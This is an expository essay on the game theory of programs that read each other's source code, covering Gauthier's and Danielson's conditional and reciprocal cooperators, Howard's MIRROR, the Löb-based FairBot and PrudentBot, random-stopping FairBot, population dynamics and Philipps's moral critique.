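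Philipps calls the bully's strategy successful and finds this disturbing. He concludes that fewer types of behaviour are both moral and rational in Chicken, which may give lawmakers more reason to intervene in such situations. But the bully succeeds only against partners that do not look at its rule. CC and RC detect that the bully would defect if they cooperated, so they defect and the bully cooperates. The bully scores 1 against each of them, and they each score 3. Its total against the four main agents is 6, which is no better than UC's or CC's and one point below RC's.

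A bully also has trouble with another bully, since two copies of "opposite" have no way to settle which of them gives way. Philipps solves the problem for one of them by moving it up a level, so that it responds to its partner's rule instead of its partner's move. This "second-degree bully" is tough with an ordinary bully, which then gives way. Its moves differ from RC's against only one of the four simple rules:

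| | Against UC | Against same | Against the bully | Against UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RC** | D | C | D | D |
| **Second-degree bully** | D | C | D | C |

The second-degree bully cooperates with UD, which defects in any case, and RC does not. This is also the only one of the four matches in which exchanging P and S changes the best move. Against UD, an agent can choose only between mutual defection and being the sole cooperator, and mutual defection is better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse in Chicken. Over the four matches in the table, RC gets 9 and the second-degree bully gets 8 in the prisoner's dilemma, and these scores are reversed in Chicken. RC makes the best possible move against all four partners in the prisoner's dilemma, as the second-degree bully does in Chicken, so the same calculation produces both the model of moral conduct and the bully.

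Philipps explains the resemblance by treating rules as strings of chromosomes that a breeder can cut and recombine. With the partners in the same order as in the table, Gauthier's rule is C, C, D, D and the ordinary bully's is D, D, C, C. Cutting both strings after the first letter and swapping the remainders produces C, D, C, C, which Philipps thinks would probably fail, and D, C, D, D, which is RC. RC therefore treats unconditional cooperators as the bully does and all other partners as Gauthier's rule does.

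The second-degree bully keeps its advantage only while its opponent remains an ordinary bully. Philipps finds that if the opponent also becomes a second-degree bully, the two are back in a stalemate.

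## How cooperating programs recognise one another

The scores in the last section depend on CC and RC always reaching a move, even against their own copies. Neither program would do so if it were written in the most obvious way. Since 1984, several authors have found ways to avoid this problem. Some programs compare their partner's text with their own, some search for a proof that the partner will cooperate, and some simulate the partner but stop at random.

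### The loop

If two CC programs each run the other to compute its move, neither ever finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on.

A time limit ends the loop but does not produce cooperation. Howard considered a program that simulates its partner for *N* steps, copies the partner's move if the simulation has finished by then, and otherwise defects. Simulating a program to its end takes at least as many steps as running it, and the simulating program must then make its own move. A program that finished its simulation would therefore take more steps than its partner. Two copies of this program have the same *N* and take the same number of steps, so neither can finish simulating the other, and both defect.

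A programmer could instead stop the simulation after a certain number of levels and supply a fixed answer. This works for CC if the fixed answer is C. The innermost program cooperates, so the program simulating it cooperates too, and so on out to the real players.

A fixed answer does not work for RC, which also tests how its partner would respond to defection. If the fixed answer is C, the partner seems to cooperate even with a defector, as UC does, so the innermost RC defects. If the fixed answer is D, the partner seems not to return cooperation, and the innermost RC again defects. The RC one level out then has a defecting partner, so it defects too, as do all the others. To make two RCs cooperate, the programmer would have to supply C for one test and D for the other, which amounts to assuming that the partner is a reciprocal cooperator.

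### Comparing the text

Howard's own solution was a program called MIRROR. It reads its partner's text, cooperates if the text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It never runs the partner, so no loop can start.

MIRROR needs a copy of its own text for the comparison. It cannot contain its full text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard avoids this regress by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The program checks that the partner's instructions match the quotation, and then that the rest of the partner's text is the same quotation. His BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a line that marks the end.

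Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, in which each player meets the other nine once. A defector gets 1 from every match, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13. If everyone runs MIRROR, every match ends in cooperation, and a small group that entered with a different program would do badly.

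Just before his own paper went to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later used programs of this kind to work out which payoffs can be stable when players submit programs for a game. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that newer, more flexible programs are not enough to prove Tennenholtz's general result, so text matching still has a theoretical use.

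Comparing source code is a very fragile way to recognise cooperators. Two otherwise identical programs will defect on each other if their comments differ, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Howard saw that inserting a few spaces into his program would produce a new type, and that a population could split into types whose members cooperated only with their own type. He regarded cooperating more widely without becoming open to exploitation as a genuine problem.

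A programmer could give a program a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate, as if they shared a gene for playing this game. Allowing such differences also answers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual and have no dilemma to solve. However, a program may contain a subroutine that it never uses, so the comparison works only if each program can tell which subroutine its partner will run. If the partner is complicated, that may be as hard as predicting its move.

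Programs can recognise each other without being copies. Howard points out that two different programs could each recognise the other without recognising itself, which he compares to symbiosis. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalises Howard's program to one that recognises a family of similar programs as well as its own copies. The definition of the family is circular, since a program belongs to it if it can recognise its partner as a member, but Nakayama proves that such programs exist.

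### Danielson's approximations

Danielson wanted programs that could cooperate with partners unlike themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his working versions of CC and RC as approximations, because it is unclear what a program that followed either rule literally would do against a copy of itself.

The two programs below, which are not Danielson's, show what an approximation can achieve. The expression `other(CC1)` is the move the other program returns when given CC1 as input.

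```
CC1(other):
    if other is a copy of CC1
        return C
    otherwise
        return other(CC1)

RC1(other):
    if other is a copy of RC1
        return C
    if other(UC) = C and other(UD) = D
        return C
    otherwise
        return D
```

RC1 and CC1 both recognise their own copies by matching text and simulate all other programs. With UC and UD as the other players, they reproduce all sixteen outcomes in the last section's prisoner's dilemma table. When they play each other, RC1's simulations show that CC1 cooperates with UC and defects on UD, so RC1 cooperates. CC1 runs RC1, which returns C, so CC1 cooperates too.

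RC1 relies on UC and UD because part of RC's rule is hard to turn into a program. The rule depends on what the partner would do if RC defected, but RC's text produces only one move against any given partner. If that move is C, the partner can never meet an RC that defects, so the programmer has to test the partner against some other program that defects. Many programs defect, and a partner that reads code may treat them differently.

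This makes RC1 easy to fool. A program that cooperates with UC and defects on every other program passes both of RC1's tests, so RC1 cooperates with it and gets 0 while the program gets 3. CC1 avoids this because it runs the program on CC1 itself and detects the defection.

CC1 has a different weakness. If it meets a version of itself with an extra space, neither program recognises the other as a copy, and they simulate each other for ever. Two versions of RC1 that differ by a space do finish, but each finds that the other defects on UC, so both defect. RC1 could protect itself from the impostor by also running its partner on RC1, but it would then loop with CC1.

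### Why there is no unique reciprocal cooperator

A better programmer could remove some but not all of these faults. Danielson used a diagonal argument to show that there is no unique reciprocal strategy. A diagonal argument takes a method that is supposed to cover every case and uses that method to build a case it gets wrong. The version here is a reconstruction of Danielson's argument.

Let R be any program that is meant to act as a reciprocal cooperator and that always returns a move. Someone who has R's text can write the following partner for it:

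```
spoiler(other):
    if R(spoiler) = C
        return D
    otherwise
        return other(spoiler)
```

The spoiler first works out whether R would cooperate with it. If R would cooperate, the spoiler defects on everybody, so R gets 0 when it should have defected. If R would defect, the spoiler copies whatever its partner does. A reciprocal cooperator should cooperate with such a partner, but R defects, and both get 1 when they could have had 2.

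R's author can add a line that handles this spoiler correctly, which makes a new program, R2. If R defected on the spoiler, for example, R2 cooperates, the spoiler copies it, and both get 2. But anyone can write a new spoiler that R2 handles incorrectly. The repairs never end, so there are many reciprocal cooperators, and each handles some partners correctly that others don't.

The argument also applies to CC, since it assumes only that R always returns a move. A program that sometimes runs forever can avoid making the wrong move only by making no move at all. Few people would submit a spoiler to a tournament except to cause trouble, so this probably matters little in practice. But two people who each try to write "the" reciprocal cooperator may write different programs, and it is not obvious that those programs will cooperate with each other.

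### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also analyse its partner's code without running it. Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. He traces the idea to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Mihály Bárász and colleagues published the program in 2014 as FairBot, and Andrew Critch later renamed it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation".

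The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A program's text can be coded as a number, so statements about what programs do can be written as statements of arithmetic.

DUPOC is safe as long as the axioms prove only true statements. If it cooperates, it has found a proof that its partner cooperates, so its partner does cooperate. It cooperates with UC because the proof is easy to find, and defects against UD because no proof exists.

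DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that one might instead expect an infinite regress, and therefore mutual defection.

The explanation is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". Löb's theorem applies to any statement P: if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Applied to DUPOC, the argument is short:

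1. If P is provable, DUPOC will find the proof and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. Step 1 follows from DUPOC's text, so the axioms can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove P.
4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. Its copy does the same.

Step 3 may look like a trick, because a proof that P would be true if it were provable does not seem to be a proof of P. Löb's theorem fills the gap with a sentence that refers to itself:

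1. Logicians can construct a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose that Q is provable. Then "if Q is provable, then P is true" is provable as well. The axioms are strong enough to verify any particular proof, so "Q is provable" is also provable. Put together, these two statements give a proof of P. The axioms can prove this whole chain of reasoning, so they prove "if Q is provable, then P is provable".
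3. The theorem starts from the assumption that the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if Q is provable, then P is true".
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to Q, so the axioms have now proved Q.
5. Since Q has a proof, the axioms also prove "Q is provable". By step 3, P follows.

Two copies of DUPOC have a tie-breaker that two copies of "same" lack. Each defects only if there is no proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem guarantees such a proof.

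As described so far, DUPOC is not a real program, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists, and an unlimited search might never end. Critch showed that the programs still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to some maximum length, such as a million characters, as long as the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind. No computer could check every possible text of a million characters, so Critch's result shows that such cooperation is possible but does not provide an efficient program for it.

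DUPOC may also defect on a partner that would have cooperated, because the shortest proof exceeds its length limit. The diagonal argument applies to DUPOC too, so it defects on its own spoiler and gets 1 when it could have got 2. But it never makes the worse mistake of cooperating with a defector.

In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a variant called CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It looks for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". This is easier to prove than "my partner cooperates", and it is closer to the wording of constrained maximization. When CIMCIC meets an exact copy of itself, the two halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial.

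Against UD, CIMCIC cannot find a proof of "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates", even though the statement is true. It is true because CIMCIC defects, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If CIMCIC did find a proof, it would cooperate and UD would still defect, so a false statement would follow from the axioms.

### PrudentBot and reciprocal cooperation

DUPOC and CIMCIC both cooperate with UC, as Gauthier's rule requires. Bárász and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which exploits UC. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and will defect on UD. UC fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects on it and gets 3.

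PrudentBot's rule is close to RC's, but it uses UD in place of an RC that defects. Like RC, PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with conditional cooperators such as DUPOC. RC1 uses UD in the same way, but an impostor that cooperates only with UC cannot fool PrudentBot, because PrudentBot needs proof that its partner will cooperate with PrudentBot itself.

PrudentBot does not always make the move that RC's rule requires. Suppose a partner defects on UD but cooperates with every other program, even those that defect on it. This partner passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. An agent that followed RC's rule exactly would defect and get 3, because the partner would cooperate in any case.

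The test against UD needs a stronger set of axioms. DUPOC defects on UD if there is no proof that UD cooperates. If the axioms contradicted each other, they would prove everything, including that UD cooperates, so DUPOC would cooperate with it. Proving that DUPOC defects on UD therefore requires ruling out a contradiction, but Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So PrudentBot also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent when it runs this test.

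With the extra assumption, two PrudentBots can cooperate, because each can prove that the other defects on UD and, by Löb's theorem, that the other cooperates with it. This solves the problem that makes two simple RCs defect on each other, but the solution is less settled than DUPOC's. Oesterheld notes that the details of the search matter more for PrudentBot when the length of proofs is limited, and that Critch and his co-authors list open questions about PrudentBot.

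### Stopping at random

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a much simpler solution that needs no proofs. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its partner's program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

```
FairBot(other):
    with probability ε
        return C
    otherwise
        return other(FairBot)
```

When two copies with ε = 0.1 meet, each has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs its partner, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once, and so on. The chance that this chain of simulations is still going after 10 programs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and after 50 programs it is about 0.5%. The chain eventually ends with probability 1, and it can end only when a program cooperates at once. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate every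 time.

A fixed limit on the number of levels would also let two copies of CC cooperate, but the programs would have to keep a shared count. A partner written by someone else would probably not pass the count along. The random stop needs no count, and only one of the two players needs to have it. The ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate with a program that always copies its partner's move, although that program would run for ever against itself.

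The cost is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with UD one time in ten and averages 0.9 in those matches, while UD averages 1.2. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer:

| ε | Average number of programs in a chain between copies | FairBot's average against UD | UD's average against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
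| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Against the ε-grounded FairBot, UD averages 3ε + 1(1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, while a program that cooperates gets 2. Defecting therefore scores higher only if ε is above 1/2. Oesterheld gives the limit as 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with UC, so it is a version of CC, not RC. It also depends on its partner's program halting. If the partner's own code makes it run forever, simulating it will not produce a move, so the tournament needs a rule that counts this failure as defection or some other fixed move.

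### Whether the different solutions work together

These programs all cooperate with exact copies of themselves, but they treat other partners differently:

| Program | Against UC | Against UD | Against a copy with a changed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | D | D | D |
| DUPOC | C | D | C |
| CIMCIC | C | D | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | C |
| ε-grounded FairBot | C | D, or C with probability ε | C |

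A program that tolerates a changed comment might still fail to cooperate with a partner built on a different principle. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines every pairing of five programs. MIRROR and the other four defect against each other, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates. The other four all cooperate with one another, although PrudentBot needs a small change first.

The match between DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot shows why such different methods are compatible. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, FairBot does too, whether it stops at random and cooperates or copies DUPOC. So if "FairBot cooperates" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Because FairBot copies its partner, playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

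Peano arithmetic has no built-in randomness, so Oesterheld represents chance as an endless string of random zeros and ones that FairBot receives as input. With ε = 1/8, for instance, FairBot cooperates immediately if the first three digits are all zero. A proof then has to consider only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that do not.

CIMCIC's match with FairBot is simpler. FairBot's text guarantees that it will cooperate if CIMCIC does, which is exactly what CIMCIC needs to prove.

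PrudentBot is the difficult case because it cooperates only with partners that defect on UD. FairBot cooperates with UD with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot would average 1.2 and FairBot 0.9, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot to accept a partner whose probability of defecting on UD meets a chosen threshold. If ε is 0.1, any threshold up to 0.9 allows the two to cooperate.

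Each of these four programs is also a best reply to each of the others, so any two of them form a program equilibrium. An author who expects to face one of the four can submit any of them without knowing which one the opponent will be. MIRROR, however, gets only about 1 against any of them.

Oesterheld calls the results reassuring, and they do show that authors can cooperate without agreeing on a method beforehand. However, he mostly ignores the limit on proof length that any real proof-searching program would need. His note also covers only four designs, all built to cooperate.

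## How the population decides which design wins

RC's total score was higher than CC's in a line-up with one agent of each kind. The ranking can change when a population has more agents of some kinds than of others.

Suppose that a large population contains a share *u* of UCs, a share *d* of UDs and a share *r* of RCs, that the rest are CCs, and that every agent meets partners at random. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average scores per match are:

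- UC: 2(1 − *d* − *r*)
- UD: 1 + 2*u*
- CC: 2 − *d*
- RC: 2 + *u* − *d*

RC therefore leads CC by *u*, or by *u*(T − R) in any prisoner's dilemma. The two agents differ only in how they treat UCs, so RC's lead is the extra payoff from exploiting a UC, T − R, multiplied by the chance of meeting one, *u*. RC leads by 0.25 points per match if a quarter of the population are UCs, by 0.01 if one agent in a hundred is a UC, and not at all if there are no UCs. This formula is a reconstruction from the decision rules, and Danielson did not publish it.

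### RC uses up its own advantage

The number of UCs will probably change if successful designs spread. In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, a review of Gauthier's book, Danielson (1988) pointed to Axelrod's ecological projection as a way to study such changes. The standard mathematical version is replicator dynamics, in which designs that score above the population's average grow in share and the others shrink.

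The table below starts with equal shares of the four agents. A design's next share is its present share multiplied by its average score and divided by the average score of the whole population. The figures are a reconstruction, in percent.

| Generation | UC | UD | CC | RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 20.2 | 31.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 39.8 | 53.9 |
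| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 42.2 | 57.6 |

RC gains on CC mainly in the first few generations. By the fifth, fewer than 1% of agents are UCs, so RC outscores CC by less than 0.01 points per match, and the ratio between the two designs hardly changes afterwards. RC ends with a larger share of the population, but CC survives. If the population had started without UCs, CC and RC would have kept equal shares throughout.

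RC largely causes the loss of its own advantage. UC scores *d* + 2*r* less than CC, so its share falls relative to CC's wherever there are UDs or RCs to exploit it. UD also declines. It never outscores RC, whose lead is 1 − *u* − *d*, the combined share of CCs and RCs.

### The moral monster

In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) replied to Annette Baier, Jean Hampton and Danielson, who had each reviewed *Morals by Agreement*. According to Philipps, Gauthier answered that the reciprocal cooperator makes a "moral monster".

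Gauthier's objection to RC is understandable, because RC exploits the one partner that would never exploit anyone, and it gains less than that partner loses. He believed that rationality and morality coincide in constrained maximization, since CC benefits others by pursuing its own gain. If RC is the more rational design, the two no longer coincide.

According to Philipps, Danielson answered on moral grounds too, though he could have replied that the tournament measures only what each agent earns for itself. He asked what a society of each kind of agent would be like. CCs support one another, but they also support UCs, which straightforward maximizers prey on, so CCs indirectly support the maximizers. In a society of RCs, both UCs and straightforward maximizers disappear.

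### How kindness can let defectors in

Danielson's reply needs an explanation of how UCs could become common enough to matter. In a population of CCs and UCs, everyone cooperates and gets 2. Since both designs score the same, the number of UCs can rise or fall by chance.

Suppose a population has 100 members and, at each step, one dies at random and a copy of another takes its place. The descendants of a single UC among 99 CCs then have about a 2% chance of making up half the population before they die out. But if new UCs keep appearing, the descendants of one of them will eventually reach half the population.

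A lone UD added to this population gets 3 from each UC and 1 from each CC, for an average of 1 + 2*u*, while the others still average almost exactly 2. The UD does better once *u* is above one half. At 60% UCs, for example, it averages 2.2. In general, the threshold is (R − P)/(T − P), so a higher temptation makes the population easier to invade. If T were 4, the threshold would be one third.

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes the same weakness in repeated games. Players who always cooperate can spread by chance in a population of tit-for-tat players, which then becomes vulnerable to players who always defect. Tit for tat, like CC, fails to hold back the players who always cooperate because it treats them exactly as it treats its own kind.

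The damage may be temporary, however. UD outscores CC only while UCs outnumber CCs, and UDs harm UCs more than they harm CCs. Two stages of an invasion show how the order changes:

| Population | UC's score | CC's score | UD's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% UC, 30% CC, 30% UD | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 30% UC, 35% CC, 35% UD | 1.3 | 1.65 | 1.6 |

In the first row, UDs score highest, and both UDs and CCs are gaining share while UCs decline. In the second, CCs outscore UDs and will replace them. The invasion becomes permanent only if chance has already eliminated the CCs or left so few that they die out before recovering. These calculations, also reconstructions, support Danielson's claim that CCs can end up supporting defectors, but they also show that CCs can recover without help from RCs.

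RCs prevent the invasion at an earlier stage. A UC that appears among RCs gets almost nothing, so it is unlikely to spread. Even in a population of 95% CCs and 5% RCs, a UC's average payoff is 1.9 and a CC's is 2, so UCs tend to die out instead of spreading by drift.

This protection can fail because RCs and CCs get the same score when there are no UCs to exploit. CCs can then replace RCs by chance, just as UCs can replace CCs. If a few RCs remain when UCs return, they gain from exploiting them and spread again, but if none remain, the population has lost this protection. RC therefore postpones the problem, perhaps for a very long time, but cannot rule it out.

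The results also depend on agents meeting in pairs. Philipps warns that a parasite that would fail in two-player games might survive by attaching itself to a cooperative group, especially if the members are anonymous. He adds that Schüßler's simulations, which relaxed Axelrod's rules, still had remarkably positive results.

### The farmer, the rabbits and the foxes

Philipps illustrates Danielson's argument with an example he credits to *Moral Artifice*. A farmer wants to get rid of foxes, so he kills all the rabbits in his fields, which are the foxes' main food. The rabbits represent unconditional cooperators and the foxes represent straightforward maximizers.

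Philipps then replaces the rabbits and foxes with people. The same reasoning would recommend eliminating the weak to deprive the wicked of their prey, or eliminating the careless to reduce the profiteers' income. His last example, written in Germany in the early 1990s, is getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis lose their main target. He thinks that once the examples involve real people, the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed. In his words, a state that considered itself bound by pure reason in this way "would have given up as a moral entity".

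Philipps finds a related argument in Jeremy Bentham's late-eighteenth-century defence of usury. Bentham thought that usurers benefited society as pikes benefit a pond of carp, by shaking people out of their sluggishness and making them take responsibility for themselves. German liberals succeeded in abolishing criminal punishment for usury, and the criminal code of 1871 did not mention it at first, although this soon changed. Philipps compares such reasoning to a theodicy, an attempt to reconcile the existence of evil with a good God, because it treats evil as a means to good. However, he does not dismiss Danielson's experiments, because people use arguments of this form in morality, law and politics, which he considers a good reason to study them.

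The example makes RC look more protective than it is in the game. The farmer gets rid of the rabbits to be free of the foxes, but RC exploits UCs because it scores 3 by doing so instead of 2, and UD also gets 3 from them. RC takes the defectors' prey for itself, which protects everyone else only as a side effect.

RC also exploits UCs when they pose no danger. If 10% of a population are UCs and the rest are CCs, a lone UD averages only 1.2 and cannot spread. If RCs replace the CCs, the UCs' average falls from 2 to 0.2, although there was no invasion to prevent. A further problem is that a UC could stop rewarding defectors by becoming a CC, which would harm nobody. Agents in the tournament cannot change their rules, however, so the number of UCs can fall only if they die out.

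Danielson's reply does show that unconditional kindness can harm third parties, which Gauthier overlooks in his objection. When UDs make up 30% of the population, CCs average 1.7 instead of 2, and the UDs may have become that common only because UCs supported them. This harm is a reason to discourage unconditional cooperation, but a weak reason to exploit the people who practise it.

### Programs that refuse to cooperate with RC

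Even measured by its own payoff, RC's advantage depends on how other agents respond to exploitation. In 1988 Danielson, who credited the strategy to Nigel Howard, wrote that he had not yet tested his claim for RC against the "unexpected deviousness" that a tournament brings out, and he invited readers to take part in one.

It does not take much deviousness to cause trouble for RC. Consider a program X that behaves like CC except that it refuses to cooperate with reciprocal cooperators. X cannot recognise them by their text, since there are many ways to write one, but it can check how they treat a UC:

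```
X(other):
    if other(UC) = D
        return D
    otherwise
        decide as CC would
```

X cooperates with UC, CC and its own copy, since all three cooperate with UC. It defects against UD, as CC does. It also defects against RC, which defects too because X would not return its cooperation, so both get 1.

The table shows the totals when one or two copies of X join the original line-up. As before, each total includes the agent's match against a copy of itself.

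| | Original four | With one X | With two Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UC** | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **UD** | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **CC** | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| **RC** | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **X** | – | 8 | 10 |

The single UC gives RC one point more than CC, but each X gives CC 2 points and RC only 1. With one X, CC and RC tie at 9, and with two, CC leads 11 to 10. X is an invented program and these totals are a reconstruction, but they show that a small change in the population can reverse the ranking.

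In a large population with a share *x* of Xs, RC's lead over CC becomes *u*(T − R) − *x*(R − P). With the usual payoffs, this is *u* − *x*, so CC does better than RC whenever Xs outnumber UCs. If enough agents act on the moral monster objection, exploiting UCs no longer raises an agent's score.

But X's average is below CC's by *r*(R − P), because X gives up a point every time it refuses to cooperate with an RC. CC cooperates with RCs and still benefits when the Xs keep the RCs' scores down. Xs therefore decline relative to CCs as long as any RCs are present. If the Xs become rarer than the UCs, RC regains its lead.

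Philipps recognised that a rule that specialises in repressing another needs support from further rules, which he calls a division of labour. But there is no incentive for the supporting rules to share the burden of repression.

One solution is to punish agents that do not punish. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Danielson cites, argued in 1984 that a social contract can keep cooperation stable only if it requires members to cooperate, join in punishing any defection, and treat anyone who does not join in as a defector. Axelrod later developed the idea and called it metanorms. Danielson connects it with what he calls selfsame cooperation, a strategy that cooperates only with agents committed to the same strategy.

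Selfsame cooperation is hard to displace once it is common, because agents of any other kind get at most 1 from each match against it, while its own members get 2 from one another. But it has trouble becoming common because it does not cooperate with CCs and RCs that would have cooperated in return. It outscores RC only if its members outnumber the CCs and RCs combined. A society of such agents would be safe from defectors, but it would also fail to cooperate with many agents that posed no threat.

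Conditional cooperators can therefore compete with one another as well as with defectors. In later simulations, Danielson (2002, *Competition among cooperators*) found that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation, and that hierarchies could form when agents exploited fellow cooperators.

### The cost of reading the other program

So far, CC and RC have examined their partners' code without any reduction in their payoffs. In practice, simulating a program or searching for a proof takes time. Danielson discusses this in the chapter "Information and its costs" of *Artificial Morality*. The calculations here are reconstructed from the standard payoffs, not taken from that chapter.

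Suppose that CC and RC each pay a cost *c* in every match, while UC and UD pay nothing because they ignore their partner's code. The table shows what a lone newcomer would get in a population made up entirely of CCs or entirely of RCs:

| Population | Members' score | Lone UC's score | Lone UD's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CC | R − *c* | R | P |
| All RC | R − *c* | S | P |

If *c* is 0.1, members of either population average 1.9. A UC among CCs gets 2, because it receives the same cooperation as everyone else but loses nothing to inspection. It can therefore invade at any positive *c*. Selection then favours UCs from the start, whereas they needed luck to become common when *c* was 0. The more UCs there are, the more UDs gain by invading.

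The UDs' invasion is also harder to reverse. Suppose a share *q* of the population are CCs and the rest are UDs. A CC averages 1 + *q* − *c* and a UD averages 1, so the CCs can spread only if *q* is greater than *c*, or greater than *c*/(R − P) in general. When reading code didn't reduce a program's payoff, any positive share of CCs was enough, as in Gauthier's original calculation. With *c* = 0.1, CCs need to be more than a tenth of the population, so if only a few survive an invasion, they will die out. RCs would face the same obstacle in a population of UDs.

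Once established, RCs resist both UCs and UDs. A UC gets 0 from them, so skipping inspection doesn't help it. A UD gets 1, which is less than the RCs get from each other as long as *c* is below R − P. With the usual payoffs, RCs could therefore lose almost a full point per match to inspection and still keep UDs out. This is a better argument for RC than the drift argument because it doesn't depend on UCs becoming common by chance.

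This assumes that RC takes no more computation to run than CC. It could easily take more, because RC applies a second test to partners that pass the first. If the extra computation reduces RC's payoff by *e*, RC outscores CC only when *u*(T − R) is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.02, UCs must make up more than 2% of the population for RC to outscore CC.

In a population with no UCs, CCs would therefore displace RCs. Once RCs had become too rare to hold UCs back, UCs would start to displace CCs, and the growing number of UCs would then make RC advantageous again. Under replicator dynamics with the usual payoffs, the three shares keep rising and falling, even without UDs.

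If everyone is an RC, every agent still loses *c* in every match by inspecting for types of partner that are no longer in the population. A population of UCs would average 2 instead of 2 − *c*, although a single UD could invade it.

Philipps makes a similar point about bargaining, which takes time. He describes a merchant who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain, and contrasts him with the American department stores that Max Weber described, where customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price and had no reason to bargain. Weber thought these stores had strongly promoted modern capitalism and had originally sold this way for religious and moral reasons. Philipps takes the case as another reason to doubt that RC is the more rational rule.

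## What evolved agents showed

Danielson saw faults in his own 1992 tournaments. The populations were tiny, they contained equal numbers of each agent, and he had written every agent by hand, for theoretical reasons. In later work he had the computer generate agents and let their numbers change with their scores.

Equal numbers favor some designs. If there is one agent of each of four kinds and each also plays its own copy, a quarter of its matches are against its own kind. A new design in a large population lacks this advantage. A single CC among 999 UDs meets only UDs and scores 1, like every other agent, so conditional cooperation gains it nothing until a second CC appears.

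Danielson wrote his agents by hand. He wrote CC because Gauthier had described it, and RC because he had noticed a gap in Gauthier's reasoning. The success of CC and RC does not show whether either would arise without a philosopher to think of it, or whether a design no philosopher would think of might beat both.

### Breeding programs

In genetic programming, a computer breeds a population of programs to solve a problem. Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, describes the individuals as hierarchical programs of various sizes and shapes. Such a program has the form of a tree. It starts with a test, each answer leads down a branch, and each branch ends in a move or leads to another test. The usual procedure has four steps:

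1. The computer assembles random programs from a stock of parts.
2. It runs each program and gives it a score.
3. It picks high-scoring programs as parents, cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps the branches. Now and then it also changes a part at random.
4. The offspring replace the old population, and the computer returns to step 2.

Ishibuchi, Ohyanagi and Nojima describe an agent's score in the prisoner's dilemma as its average payoff against the other agents in the same population. A program that does well in one generation may do badly in a later one because its partners have changed. Koza extends the method to two populations that evolve at the same time.

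Danielson's *Evolutionary Models of Cooperative Mechanisms* (1998) brought genetic programming to artificial morality. The parent programs below show how swapping branches can produce a familiar agent, though they do not come from his study.

```
Parent 1:
    if reply(other, C) = C
        return C
    otherwise
        return D

Parent 2:
    if reply(other, D) = C
        return D
    otherwise
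        return C
```

Parent 1 is CC. Parent 2 defects on anyone who would put up with defection and cooperates with everyone else, even UD, so it makes the same moves as Philipps's second-degree bully. Suppose the computer cuts out Parent 1's "return C" and puts the whole of Parent 2 in its place:

```
Child:
    if reply(other, C) = C
        if reply(other, D) = C
            return D
        otherwise
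            return C
    otherwise
        return D
```

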